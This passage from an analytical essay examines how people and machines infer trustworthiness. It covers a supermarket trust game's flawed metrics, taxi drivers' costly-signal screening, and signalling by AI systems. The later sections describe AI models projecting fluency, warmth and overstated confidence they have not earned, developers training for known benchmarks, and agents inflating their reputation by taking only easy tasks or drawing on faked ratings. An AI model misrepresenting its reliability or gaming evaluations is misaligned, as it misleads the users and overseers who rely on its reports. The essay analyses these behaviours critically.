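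| Outcome | Relative trustworthiness | Tasks completed for X ÷ tasks X presented | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Absolute trustworthiness is meant to measure how well the participant works for X, and relative trustworthiness is meant to measure whether she will do a task when X asks. Taking little time and few moves per task indicates high ability.

The honesty formula counts lies, so someone who never lies should score 0. Yet the paper's tables report average honesty close to 1 in a game where hardly anyone lied. The formulas for commitment and both fairness measures have the same mismatch with the reported figures. Those figures are presumably one minus the formula's result, which would give the invented participant an honesty score of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The difference is easy to correct, but an engineer who copied the printed formula and assumed that higher was better would build an agent that ranked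 liars as the most honest teammates. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, repeats the formulas unchanged.

Moves per task shows a similar mismatch. The formula divides the number of moves by the length of the shortest route, so an efficient participant should score not much above 1, but the reported averages are about 50 and 60. These are too high to be plausible ratios and look like plain step counts. If so, the scores don't correct for some participants having drawn more distant products than others.

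A single event can also affect several measures. The invented participant's one lie worsens her honesty and fairness 1 scores. It also lowers her favouritism score and both outcome measures, because it replaces a completed task for X. An agent that treated all of these as independent evidence would penalise her several times for the same act. The fairness measures are also unreliable with few tasks. One lie in six tasks creates a gap of 17 percentage points, and the formula divides by zero if a participant accepts nothing from Z.

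Most of these measures also require more knowledge than a working teammate would have. To calculate favouritism, X must know what the participant did for Z, and to count lies, it must be able to check what people tell it. The simulation recorded this information automatically. A rescue robot would have to find out who else the firefighter had helped, and look behind her to see whether the passage was really clear.

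### How well the cues matched what people reported

Centeio Jorge and colleagues compared the logged cues with participants' ratings of themselves. They used Bayesian statistics, which give a range of credible values for each correlation and a probability that it is above zero. Participants' overall ratings of their own trustworthiness towards X had a correlation of 0.5 with relative trustworthiness, with a credible range from 0.2 to 0.7. The correlation with absolute trustworthiness was 0.3, with a range from 0 to 0.5. Squaring the correlations shows that the self-ratings shared about 25 percent of their variation with relative trustworthiness and 9 percent with absolute trustworthiness.

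Participants rated themselves just after playing, so they may have based their ratings on what they remembered doing in the game. A person who had fetched eight products for X and two for Z would naturally report having looked out for X. The agreement therefore shows that people's accounts of the game roughly matched the log, but not that either reflects a lasting trait.

The results for the separate properties were weaker. Self-rated benevolence towards X had a correlation of 0.3 with favouritism, with a 98 percent probability that the true correlation was positive. Self-rated ability was only weakly related to time per task (−0.2) and moves per time (0.2), and not at all to moves per task. The researchers had expected people with good memories to take shorter routes, but most participants walked along every aisle until they found the product. Participants also had no one to compare themselves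 with when they rated their ability. The server responded more slowly to participants who lived further from it, which may have partly affected the time measures.

Self-rated integrity had correlations of 0.1 with honesty, 0.2 with fairness 1 and zero with the two measures based on giving up. These correlations are weak evidence about whether the cues are good, because a correlation needs variation in both measures, and very few participants lied and almost none gave up. The self-ratings also had limited variation, as every participant in the normal group chose the highest score on two of the five integrity statements.

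The attempts to create variety only partly worked. People in the benevolence group rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 out of 7 on average, against 3.6 in the normal group. But favouritism averaged about 0.6 in both groups, with only a 77 percent probability that the benevolence group's true average was higher. The story about friendship seems to have affected how people felt about X more than how often they helped it.

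Participants in the ability group, who could see the whole shop, took about 51 seconds per task, compared with 71 in the normal group, though the ranges for the two averages overlapped widely. They also varied less in their number of moves per task, with a standard deviation of 8 compared with 31 in the normal group. The researchers had wanted more variation, but participants who could see the whole shop didn't have to search, so differences in search skill no longer mattered.

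The integrity group behaved almost the same as the normal group. Its members only imagined that their personal score would become money, and many participants seemed to forget the story once they began to play.

### A correlation built into the formulas

The results show a correlation of 0.8 between favouritism and relative trustworthiness. Most of this correlation follows from the rules of the game, so it isn't strong evidence that benevolence is the best guide to whether a person will do what an agent asks.

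X presents a new product whenever the participant finishes one of X's tasks, and also whenever she accepts one of Z's. Apart from the product still on display when time runs out, the number of tasks X presents therefore equals the number she accepts from both agents. Every accepted task that ends before the time limit ends in a success, a lie or a give-up. Let s(X) and s(Z) be the numbers of tasks completed for each agent, and f the total number of lies and give-ups. Then

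favouritism = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Z))

relative trustworthiness ≈ s(X) / (s(X) + s(Z) + f).

The two measures have the same numerator and their denominators differ only by f, so relative trustworthiness is favouritism multiplied by the share of accepted tasks that the participant completed. In the invented log, this is 5/9 × 9/10 = 5/10. If a participant never lies or gives up, f is zero and the two measures are almost equal. Since f was zero for most participants, the measures were bound to correlate highly whatever the participants' motives. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this correlation because of the definitions.

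This also makes relative trustworthiness a strange measure of whether someone will do a task when asked. A participant who works as hard as she can, never lies and divides her help equally between the agents scores only 0.5. To score 1, she would have to ignore Z completely. She had been told that somebody else would collect whatever she declined, so declining X did no harm, but it lowers her score in the same way as a lie or an abandoned task.

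The absolute measure is similarly linked to speed. Everyone played for ten minutes, so people who took less time per task completed more tasks, including more for X. This mostly explains the correlation of −0.7 between time per task and absolute trustworthiness.

A designer could avoid the problem by calculating the cues and the outcomes from different periods. For example, the designer could use favouritism in the first five minutes to predict which requests the participant accepts in the last five. The formulas would still resemble each other, but a high correlation would then mean that the participant's preference had lasted.

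### Cues that fit more than one property

A participant who gives up on a product may lack commitment or may be unable to find it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treated giving up as a lack of persistence, and so as a matter of integrity, because they considered the task feasible and everyone had tried it in a tutorial. Their game had no separate category for failing despite trying. They later suggested that a better task would let people lie, give up or fail through lack of ability, and would let the observer tell these apart.

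The rewards make their choice more doubtful. A participant who was stuck could always gain 15 personal points by lying instead of giving up, without the team losing any more points. One who still pressed "Give up" sacrificed those 15 points to tell the truth. If the agent lowers its estimate of her integrity for this, it penalises the most honest option open to someone who can't find the product.

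Unequal treatment is ambiguous too. If a participant lies to Z but not to X, she may be loyal to X or unfair to Z. The researchers counted extra help for X as benevolence, because helping a friend need not harm anyone else, and counted unequal lying as unfairness, because it harms the person lied to. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend on a moral judgement about the act as well as on the log. To Z, favouritism towards X looks like a lack of benevolence, so the two agents should form different beliefs about the same person from the same records.

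Some cues disappear when people know that someone is observing them. Participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and had a researcher on the call while they played. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that this discouraged lying and giving up, though they also think the game may have given people no strong reason to do either. The difference matters for integrity, because honest people and people who behave well only when watched would both be expected to have spotless records under observation. The firefighter's record would be ambiguous in the same way if she knew that the robot was scoring her.

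### Effort as a hidden property

Participants in the pilot seemed to be following a plan of their own, so the researchers added a question about goals. The remaining 50 participants answered it and could tick as many options as they liked. Thirty-nine said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and 34 to collect them as fast as possible. Twenty-six had looked for products whose icons seemed easy, 25 had looked for products that were close, and 16 had tried to maximise their personal score. Only two said they had aimed to help X in particular, and two said the same of Z. Some participants remarked that they did not see the agents as teammates and that the questions about benevolence made no sense to them.

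Centeio Jorge and colleagues had already included *strategy*, the costs and benefits a person perceives in a task, as another hidden property in their conceptual model. They drew on the *law of least effort*, which holds that people tend to choose the easier of two equally rewarding tasks. Every product in the supermarket earned the same points, so the law predicts that participants would pick whichever was easier to fetch, regardless of who had asked for it.

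The effort a task takes depends on the person. Someone with a good visual memory can easily return to a shelf she passed two minutes ago, while someone else has to search for it again. Ability therefore affects willingness as well as competence. Benevolence can be included in the same calculation as an extra benefit. Suppose one participant would walk up to 10 extra steps to help X, and another would walk none. If X's product is 20 steps away and Z's is 12, the first participant goes to X and the second goes to Z. If the distances are reversed, both go to X, and an observer can't tell from their choice which of them is benevolent towards X. An agent estimating a teammate's benevolence should therefore give most weight to the occasions when helping the agent was the harder option.

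The favouritism formula counts every completed task equally, regardless of these distances. The software chose at random which products the agents requested, so a participant who always took the nearer product would in effect be choosing between X and Z at random. Over ten tasks, this alone would give favouritism scores a standard deviation of about 0.16. The researchers report about 0.2 in both the normal and benevolence groups. Much of the variation in the scores could therefore have come from which products the two agents happened to request, rather than from how participants felt about X.

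The evidence for least effort is indirect, coming from what participants said about their goals and what the researchers saw them do while playing. Centeio Jorge and colleagues logged the distance to each product but did not report whether participants usually chose the nearer one, which would have been a direct test. They speculate that strategy is important and leave the question to further research. In the thesis, Centeio Jorge concludes more firmly that ability, benevolence and integrity were not enough to predict which task a person would choose next or how well they would do it, and that choices seemed to depend more on how the person weighed benefits against drawbacks. Centeio Jorge adds that the three properties probably still influence this weighing. A kind person may count a teammate's success as a benefit, and a person with strict principles may count a lie as a drawback.

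This fits a ten-minute game with scripted strangers better than a team that has worked together for years. Benevolence takes time to develop, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out, and their participants had met X only minutes earlier. So a weak effect of benevolence in these conditions does not justify having the rescue robot ignore a firefighter's loyalty to her crew.

### Nothing to check the measures against

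Even a large study with perfectly varied behaviour could not show whether favouritism measures benevolence, because the researcher would need to know how benevolent each participant really was, and no instrument provides that. Researchers have no fixed point for benevolence like the freezing point of water, which can be used to check a thermometer.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, call the lack of ground truth their main challenge. They warn that researchers can reason in a circle by defining trustworthiness, deriving measures from the definition, designing a task to suit the measures and then finding that everything agrees. The correlation of 0.8 is a small example of this. Self-ratings only partly solve the problem, since people can misjudge themselves or want to look good. When self-rated integrity and logged honesty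 disagree, researchers can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong.

As an alternative, Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose judging a model by the results of the decisions it leads to. An agent that uses cues to decide when to rely on people would compete with agents that always trust, never trust or trust at random. If the cues are informative, the agent that uses them should achieve more. Researchers could then observe whether the team did better instead of trying to measure people's inner qualities.

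The comparison is only informative if people sometimes fail to do what they agreed to do. If participants complete 49 of every 50 tasks they accept, an agent that always trusts them will be right 98 percent of the time, and a more sophisticated model can barely improve on that. The supermarket came close to this. To test a model of integrity, a designer needs a task in which a fair number of people break their word, which is hard to arrange with volunteers on a call with the researcher.

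Good decisions would also leave the hidden properties uncertain. An agent might believe that a participant likes Z when she actually prefers short walks. It would correctly predict that she will choose Z's next product if the product is nearby, but its prediction will fail as soon as Z asks for something at the far end of the shop. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a hidden property, and much stronger evidence comes from success across settings where the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

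### Later measures

The same group used different cues in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023). Another 54 people worked with a simulated robot to move boxes out of a house. They could carry light boxes alone, and medium ones very slowly, but heavy boxes took two. Each person played twice, and for half of them the robot performed badly in the second game, breaking some boxes and putting others in the wrong place. The researchers logged how often participants called for help, how quickly they answered the robot's calls, how often they carried boxes with the robot rather than alone, and how many boxes they broke.

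Only response time showed a statistically significant effect. Among people whose robot failed, the average time to answer its calls rose from 15 seconds to 30, while in the other group it fell from 12 to 7. The researchers also let participants skip unwanted boxes by breaking them, much as the supermarket participants could lie, but hardly anyone broke one on purpose. An advantage of response time is that it can be measured for everyone, whereas most people never lie or break anything.

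Slower answers are an ambiguous cue. *Exploring the effect of automation failure* treats them as a sign that participants had become less trustworthy towards the robot. But 22 of the 27 people with the failing robot mentioned its performance or their trust in it when explaining why they changed strategy. Helping a robot that drops boxes is a poor use of limited time, so their delay may show good judgement about the task as much as reduced benevolence. The researchers did not try to measure participants' ability, because the game had only a team score and the robot's mistakes affected it.

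In a later experiment in the thesis, Centeio Jorge asked participants directly about their willingness instead of inferring it from behaviour. Seventy-two people took part in a simulated search and rescue, first in a trial on their own and then with two virtual robots. After the trial, they rated on a six-point scale how willing they were to rescue victims who were close, far away, on dry ground or in water. Average willingness was 5.8 for dry ground and 3.8 for water. Distance made less difference, with averages of 5.7 for nearby victims and 5.0 for distant ones.

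The experiment also logged two kinds of behaviour that might reveal willingness. The first was changes to the robot's plan for dividing up the work, which half the participants could make before a mission began. They made 0.4 changes on average to plans based on their stated willingness and 1.2 to plans that ignored it, so their behaviour was consistent with what they had said. The second was *compliance*, the share of a participant's rescues that took place in the areas assigned to her. If she rescued four victims and one of them was in the robot's area, her compliance was 3/4. Compliance stayed high under both kinds of plan, so a robot could not have inferred from it alone that people were less content with one kind. They may have accepted unwelcome assignments once the mission had started.

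The agreement between participants' answers and their changes to the plans is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had told them to imagine that they disliked going into the water. The researchers also slowed the participants' figures in the water, played a repeated beep there and asked them to keep their time in it short. People who followed these instructions would report low willingness and change plans that sent them into the water, whatever they felt. The study shows that a direct question can detect a preference the researchers induced, but not how well it would detect a real reluctance that a firefighter might prefer to hide. Asking also takes time, and experts who discussed a related planning tool for the thesis doubted that users would always want to supply the extra information.

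*Performance in Human-AI Teams* studies willingness through *commitment*, which here means a sense of moral and social obligation between teammates rather than a low rate of giving up. In an online experiment with 1,988 people, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI teammate, compared performance in individual and team competitions, and measured trust by how much participants delegated. Unlike in the supermarket example, a difference in performance between the two groups is unlikely to reflect ability, because random assignment makes them equally skilled on average. But random assignment alone doesn't show that commitment caused the difference, since people might also work differently with an AI because they expect it to do most of the job. The comparison also describes only group averages, while the rescue robot has to decide about one firefighter and can't randomly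 assign her to a different teammate to see whether she tries harder.

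## Checking whether a cue can be faked

The volunteers who fetched products and moved boxes gained almost nothing by fooling the agents, but a working teammate may gain a good deal. If the firefighter learns that the robot treats quick replies as evidence of willingness and gives willing people the safer jobs, she can answer every call within two seconds with no intention of hurrying, and still arrive late. Before giving the cue any weight, the robot needs to know how hard it would be for a person who lacked the property to produce the same cue.

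### Mimicry and camouflage

Bacharach and Gambetta illustrate mimicry with a benevolent uncle, who smiles to show that he is kind, and a wicked uncle, who smiles to seem kind. A child who sees only the smile can't tell them apart. A robber posing as a passenger can also camouflage a bad sign, such as by wearing long sleeves over a tattoo that would alarm a driver. A harmless passenger with the same tattoo may cover it too, because he expects drivers to misjudge him. So when a bad sign is easy to hide, a driver can infer very little from not seeing it.

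A mimic can also impersonate a particular person, as the trainee at Hambros pointed out. Faces are harder to copy than voices. A reputation is only as safe as the means of identifying its owner. This is a serious weakness for software agents because they have no face to recognise.

### When a mimic cannot afford the signal

Gambetta went on to test these ideas with the sociologist Heather Hamill. Gambetta and Hamill, in *Streetwise*, their 2005 book on how taxi drivers judge strangers, give two conditions under which every genuine passenger sends a signal and no mimic does:

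- The "can" condition: a genuine passenger gains more from being treated as genuine than the signal costs him.
- The "cannot" condition: a mimic gains less from being treated as genuine than the signal costs him.

The "can" condition is usually easy to meet, because a passenger whom the driver can see or hear can communicate with almost no effort, for example by smiling. But a robber can smile just as easily, so a smile fails the "cannot" condition, as do most of the things a passenger might say or wear. Drinking from the cup one has offered a guest meets both conditions, because an honest host can do it safely but a poisoner would swallow the poison.

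High cost alone does not make a signal reliable. In the taxi game, a good passenger gains 2 by getting in and a robber gains 4. A signal that costs both the same can't separate them, because it would have to cost less than 2 for the good passenger to send it and more than 4 to deter the robber. If it cost 3, only robbers would send it. A reliable signal has to cost a mimic more than it costs an honest sender. Beckert recounts the original example from the economist Michael Spence, who argued that a diploma helps employers pick out good workers only if good workers find it easier to earn.

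An equal price can work if the honest party has more to gain. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model trustees who differ in how long they expect a relationship to last. Let T be the trustee's payoff from abusing trust once, R the payoff from honouring it in one round, and P the payoff if nobody trusts him. A long-term trustee has a probability δ of another round after each one, so he expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A signal with cost c separates him from a trustee who would cheat at once if

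R/(1 − δ) − P > c > T − P.

Suppose R is 2, T is 4, P is 1 and δ is 0.75. The long-term trustee expects 2/0.25 = 8, so he gains 7 by winning trust, while the cheat gains only 3. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by between 3 and 7 will therefore separate them, because only the long-term trustee still gains by sending it. An employee who moves house to be near a new job sends a signal of this kind, since someone already looking for another post would not bother. A taxi passenger who will never see the driver again has no future dealings with him to gain from, so the driver needs signs that are harder for a robber to produce.

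The harm to a mimic may also come after it gives the signal. *How online misinformation works* (2025) contrasts the peacock's tail, which takes a lot of energy to grow, with the plumage badges that some small birds wear to signal that they win fights. The badge takes little energy to grow, but a weak bird that wears one fares badly when a rival challenges it. Similarly, a three-year guarantee on a used car costs a dealer little if the dealer's cars are sound and a lot if they break down.

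Most signals only partly separate honest people from mimics. Some robbers already own a good suit, and a few stand to gain enough to make buying one worthwhile. Gambetta and Hamill call such a signal *semi-sorting*. It remains informative while few mimics use it, so honest people keep using it, but this also makes it worth copying. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of harmless frogs that have the same bright colours as poisonous ones. The resemblance protects the harmless frogs but makes the warning less effective for both kinds.

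### How imitation weakens a sign

Some invented numbers show how much information a driver loses. Suppose that 95 percent of good passengers show a certain sign, such as hailing from the door of a respectable hotel, and that 10 percent of bad ones do. The driver starts out thinking that a passenger is as likely to be bad as good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passenger who shows the sign is good is

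(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90.

Robbers then learn that drivers stop at hotel doors, and 80 percent of robbers start to wait there. The same calculation now gives 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54, so the sign has become almost useless even though good passengers behave as before. Its usefulness depends on the ratio of the rate among good passengers to the rate among robbers, which has fallen from 95/10 = 9.5 to 95/80, or about 1.2.

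The result also depends on the *base rate*, here the share of good passengers among all those the driver meets. The table gives the probability that a passenger is good once the driver has seen the sign. In the last column, the passenger shows two signs of this quality.

| Share of good passengers | One sign, shown by 10% of bad types | One sign, shown by 80% of bad types | Two independent signs, each shown by 10% of bad types |
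|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 12% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% | 99% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 99.98% |

A driver who could lose 297 to gain 3 needs to be more than 99 percent sure that a passenger is harmless. If 98 percent of passengers are harmless, waiting at the hotel door is a good enough sign as long as fewer than about 47 percent of harmful passengers wait there. In a district where only 90 percent are harmless, the limit falls to about 9 percent. Drivers therefore need better signs in dangerous places, as Gambetta and Hamill point out.

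A second independent sign, as strong as the first, raises the ratio from 9.5 to about 90, because the ratios multiply. Faking several signs also costs more than faking one. If each sign costs a robber 1.5 to fake, he can fake two and still profit from a ride worth 4 to him, but faking three would cost 4.5. The ratios can't simply be multiplied when the signs aren't independent. A robber who thinks of the hotel door will probably also think of carrying a suitcase, so the suitcase adds little evidence.

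### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

Gambetta and Hamill wanted to know whether people whose lives depend on such judgements look for signs that are hard to fake. They interviewed 45 taxi drivers and dispatchers in Belfast over twenty weeks in 2001. They also talked to 40 ordinary customers, 10 whose appearance put drivers off, 10 "runners" and three robbers who had posed as good customers. In New York they interviewed 63 drivers, though language problems and suspicion spoiled some of the interviews. They also rode with Belfast drivers at work, sat in dispatch offices and collected press reports of attacks. To recruit drivers in Belfast, they sometimes phoned for a taxi and explained themselves only during the ride, and they admit that this was also a form of mimicry.

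Gambetta and Hamill chose interviews and observation, and accept that these can't provide a proper scientific test. They had considered two more controlled designs. One was to have drivers judge photographs of passengers, but a real driver would want to know the time, the street and whether there was a football match in town. The other was a laboratory game for money, which would have made no use of what drivers know about their city.

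Möllering's (2006) review of the book lists the drivers' preferences. They preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, "white" to "black", wealthier to poorer, single passengers to groups and people they knew to strangers. They favoured passengers who phoned over those who hailed them in the street, and calm, candid or self-absorbed passengers over agitated, shifty or inquisitive ones. Catholic and Protestant drivers each preferred their own side, and Spanish drivers in New York preferred Spanish passengers. *Entry Points*, a review in the Times Literary Supplement, adds that it usually took at least two or three bad signs to make a driver refuse.

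A smile, a business suit or a skullcap alone did not reassure drivers, because any criminal could put one on. Drivers trusted a suit more at a business address and a skullcap more outside a synagogue. Some cues had a purely local meaning. In Belfast, a sober passenger on a Saturday night made drivers suspicious, and New York drivers counted teenage girls among the passengers they dreaded most.

Drivers first *screened* passengers, using whatever they could see or the dispatcher could tell them. One West Belfast dispatcher asked the drivers which addresses were safe. But a phone booking does not prove that the caller is trustworthy. In December 2000 a bogus call lured the Belfast driver Trevor Kell to a place where a gunman shot him dead.

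If screening left drivers unsure, they *probed* by getting the passenger to reveal more. A Catholic driver could often infer a young man's religion from the club he wanted to go to. Questions about the area work the same way, because someone who grew up there can answer them without effort, while an outsider would have to study. Passengers could also test drivers this way, and one driver said that asking for directions in the wrong district could get him "bricked".

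Drivers also took precautions in case they could not detect the trick. Many Belfast drivers relied on a tough manner to deter attackers. New York drivers, mostly immigrants who saw themselves as outsiders, carried little cash and gave robbers what they asked for. In trust-game terms, carrying less cash lowers the loss L rather than raising the probability p, so a driver can accept a passenger she is less certain about.

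Möllering agrees that the study achieved its aim of showing that people deciding whether to trust look for signs and give more credit to those that are hard to fake, but he doubts that this explains trust. The drivers' signs were only semi-sorting, many drivers spoke of gut feelings, and some had to "shut off" the thought of certain risks to work at all. For Möllering, trust begins with this leap beyond the evidence. He also faults the book for ignoring James Henslin, who had become a cab driver in St. Louis and reported in 1968 that drivers judged passengers by sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety. Gambetta and Hamill could reply that a driver who is 99.5 percent certain has good reason to stop checking, and that not dwelling on the remaining half percent is a way of coping with a decision already made. That reply does not help if the signs leave her well short of the certainty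 she needs and she stops checking anyway, which the interviews can't rule out.

A more damaging problem is that nobody knows whether the refused passengers were dangerous, which Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge in the book, according to The Times Literary Supplement. The study can show that drivers value signs that are hard to fake, but not that relying on those signs keeps them safe. They also failed to find any of the sectarian attackers or violent robbers they had hoped to interview, so most of what they report about mimics comes from drivers and newspapers.

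Harman, in *Sharing the knowledge*, doubts that all the drivers' anecdotes are true. He also complains that the book overlooks the gangs behind Belfast's taxis. He says these gangs beat customers who cheat drivers, which makes the taxis unusually safe. If he is right, some passengers behaved well because the gangs would punish a mimic afterwards, whatever signs he had shown. But the book does describe paramilitary ties to taxi firms, and it reports that seventeen Belfast drivers have been killed since 1972, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the taxis are unusually safe.

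### Honest passengers with the wrong cues

In the invented example, 5 percent of harmless passengers lack the reassuring sign. Of 1,000 passengers, 980 are harmless, and 49 of those lack the sign. The other 20 are dangerous, and 18 of them lack it. A driver who stops only for passengers who show the sign refuses 67 people, 49 of whom would have paid and done her no harm.

Young black men in New York and groups of young men in Belfast can't remove the features that put taxi drivers off, so to get a ride they must add reassuring ones, which other passengers don't need to do. Some black passengers send a white friend to hail the taxi, as black English footballers have had to do in London at night. The "can" condition fails for others, who have no reassuring signal they are able to give and so walk home.

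Gambetta and Hamill defend the drivers in what they call an ethical digression. They quote the philosopher Jon Elster, who asks whether using ethnic markers would still be unacceptably unfair if drivers who ignored them were almost certain to be killed. They also argue that the drivers are no more racist than they are sexist or ageist for preferring women and older people. Elster's extreme case shows at most that using such a cue could be excusable. Justifying an ordinary refusal requires evidence that the cue predicts danger well enough, which the study could not provide. Even if the cue were accurate, drivers who relied on it would still refuse the 49 harmless passengers. The rescue robot has less excuse than a driver at night, because it can watch the firefighter lift a beam instead of guessing her strength from her sex or age.

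### What a language model can show at no cost

A machine's cue can be faked if a less trustworthy machine could produce it just as easily. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) names three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something to send it. Written messages used to have some of each, because a careful letter took time and skill, but generative AI weakens all three.

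In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured how closely applicants' cover letters matched the job posts on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work, and found that a close match predicted hiring. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same site after it gave some workers a tool that wrote the letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the posts more closely, and the correlation between a close match and a callback from the employer fell by 52 percent. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead.

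This resembles the hotel door after the robbers have found it. The correlation describes how employers reacted but doesn't directly measure how much a tailored letter still revealed about ability. Employers' shift to work histories also hurts capable newcomers, who have no history to show and no longer gain much by writing a good letter.

*Fluency* is the most obvious of the cues that a language model can produce easily. A model can write an equally polished paragraph whether its answer is right or wrong, so polish is weak evidence that the answer is right. Such cues can mislead readers even when nobody intends to deceive them. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that cues in the wording of AI-written diabetes advice misled readers about whether a person had written it.

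*Warmth* is just as easy to fake, since a developer can give the same friendly tone to a careful model and a careless one. Between people, kind words are some evidence of sincerity because they take effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that AI help removes this effort, so a recipient can no longer tell someone who feels gratitude or remorse from someone who merely knows that the occasion calls for it. If everyone responds by writing even more warmly, nobody gains. Experiments are needed to measure how much such cues sway people in practice.

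An apology can work as a signal under the right conditions. Rosenstock describes a 2018 model, built with Cailin O'Connor, of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who cheated could apologise to show that they meant to cooperate from then on. Cooperation could evolve if apologies left the apologiser worse off or were hard to fake, provided that the same players met often enough and some were willing to accept an apology. A chatbot's apology for a wrong date takes no effort and does not make the next date any more likely to be right, whereas a developer who backs an apology by tracking down the cause and retraining the model has to put in work.

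*Stated confidence* is free as long as nobody keeps score. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time but always claims to be 95 percent sure. One common scoring rule takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The overconfident model averages

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36,

whereas if it claimed 60 percent it would average 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Once users choose models by this score, exaggeration costs the developer customers. The words "95 percent sure" have not become any harder to print, but a false claim now has consequences, as with the birds' badges.

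Companies that build AI also send signals that take little effort to send. Rosenstock uses the term *beneficence signalling* for the ways developers show that their technology and methods are good for society. These include statements of ethical principles, fairness scores and agreeing to independent audits. A statement of principles may honestly describe what its writers intend and still be useless for predicting what the company will do, if nothing in the company or its market makes it act on those principles.

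### Records, outside tests and work that others can check

A checkable result gives the trustor evidence that a weak machine can't produce at will. A model that must submit a proof for a computer to check, or a program to be run on tests the model has never seen, has to solve the problem to pass. If the rescue robot weighs as much as the firefighter and drives across the floor before she does, that is better evidence that the floor will hold her than any report the robot could write. However, it tests only the strip of floor under the robot's wheels.

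When a trustor can't check the work itself, outside tests are the best alternative, but they become less reliable once developers aim for high scores on them. Rosenstock connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When British colonial officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it. A developer can train a model for a well-known test without improving it at much else, or advertise a test the model did well on and leave out related ones it did badly on. A test is hardest to fake when an outsider picks the questions, keeps them secret and publishes every result.

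A long record takes a lot of work to build honestly, but an agent or its developer can make one look better than it should. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, stores every forecast on a blockchain, a shared ledger, so the developer can't edit forecasts afterwards and a buyer can recompute the scores instead of trusting the organiser. But a developer who could enter twenty agents that merely guess could still mislead the buyer by advertising only the luckiest. If each has a 5 percent chance of an impressive record, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The buyer therefore also needs to know how many agents the developer entered.

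Ratings from other users can be even easier to fake. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries in which AI agents list themselves and rate one another, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements on three blockchains in which more than 98 percent of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

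*AgentValve* also points out that a buyer who turns such a score directly into a payment decision may put any amount of money at risk. This is dangerous because the "cannot" condition compares the cost of faking with the benefit, which grows with the size of the job. If an agent can fake a good record for $50, the record is reasonable evidence for a $20 job but worthless for a $5,000 one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a design in which client ratings suffice for minor tasks, but for major ones either other parties repeat the work with their own money at stake or the agent supplies a cryptographic proof.

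Credentials address the problem of identity. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a scheme in which a marketplace signs a statement about a seller's track record, the selling agent stores it, and a buying agent checks the signature. The signature shows who issued the statement, so a mimic can't simply write one. The statement could still be false, so the buyer has to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Gambetta and Hamill report a low-tech version from Derry, where over two-thirds of the taxis were illegal. An owners' association there proposed a common logo with one number for the firm and another for the driver.

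*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes letting users insist on at least two independent audits before dealing with an agent, which gives some protection against a careless auditor. If each auditor wrongly passes 10 percent of bad agents and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of bad agents get past both. If both auditors run the same public test, an agent that fools one will probably fool the other, so the second audit adds little.

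### Cheap cues between partners

Much useful communication takes little effort, and a team that demanded laborious proof of everything would get little done. Rosenstock starts from a game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends one of two messages to a second player, who has to say whether it was heads or tails. Both win if the answer is right, so neither can gain by misleading the other. Any two messages will therefore work, however easy they are to send, once the players have settled on what they mean.

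*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) cites the biologists Lachman, Számadó and Bergstrom, who argue that signals that demand little of the sender, and even language, can arise between individuals whose interests only partly coincide. It also warns that imposing a penalty for signalling could stop useful signals, because in its simulations the listeners gain most from a signal, while the sender would bear the penalty.

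Przepiorka and Diekmann found something similar when people played their game in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. They had expected a chance to send a costly signal to increase trust when trusters had good reason to be wary. The chance to signal did not increase trust overall, and it reduced trust under some conditions. They attribute this to the many short-term trustees who honoured trust anyway, for unselfish reasons. Where most people are already trustworthy, a costly signal adds little, and trusters may needlessly suspect those who don't send one.

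So the firefighter can learn something from a plain message that the floor will hold, provided that the robot's makers built it to protect her. But whether they did is a hidden property, and she can't infer it from the message, because a robot built without regard for her safety could send the same words. Even a robot built to protect her can be wrong about the floor. The wording can also be slanted if the manufacturer shares only some of her interests. For example, a manufacturer that doesn't want anyone hurt may still prefer "safe" to "probably safe" because its robots sell better when they sound decisive.

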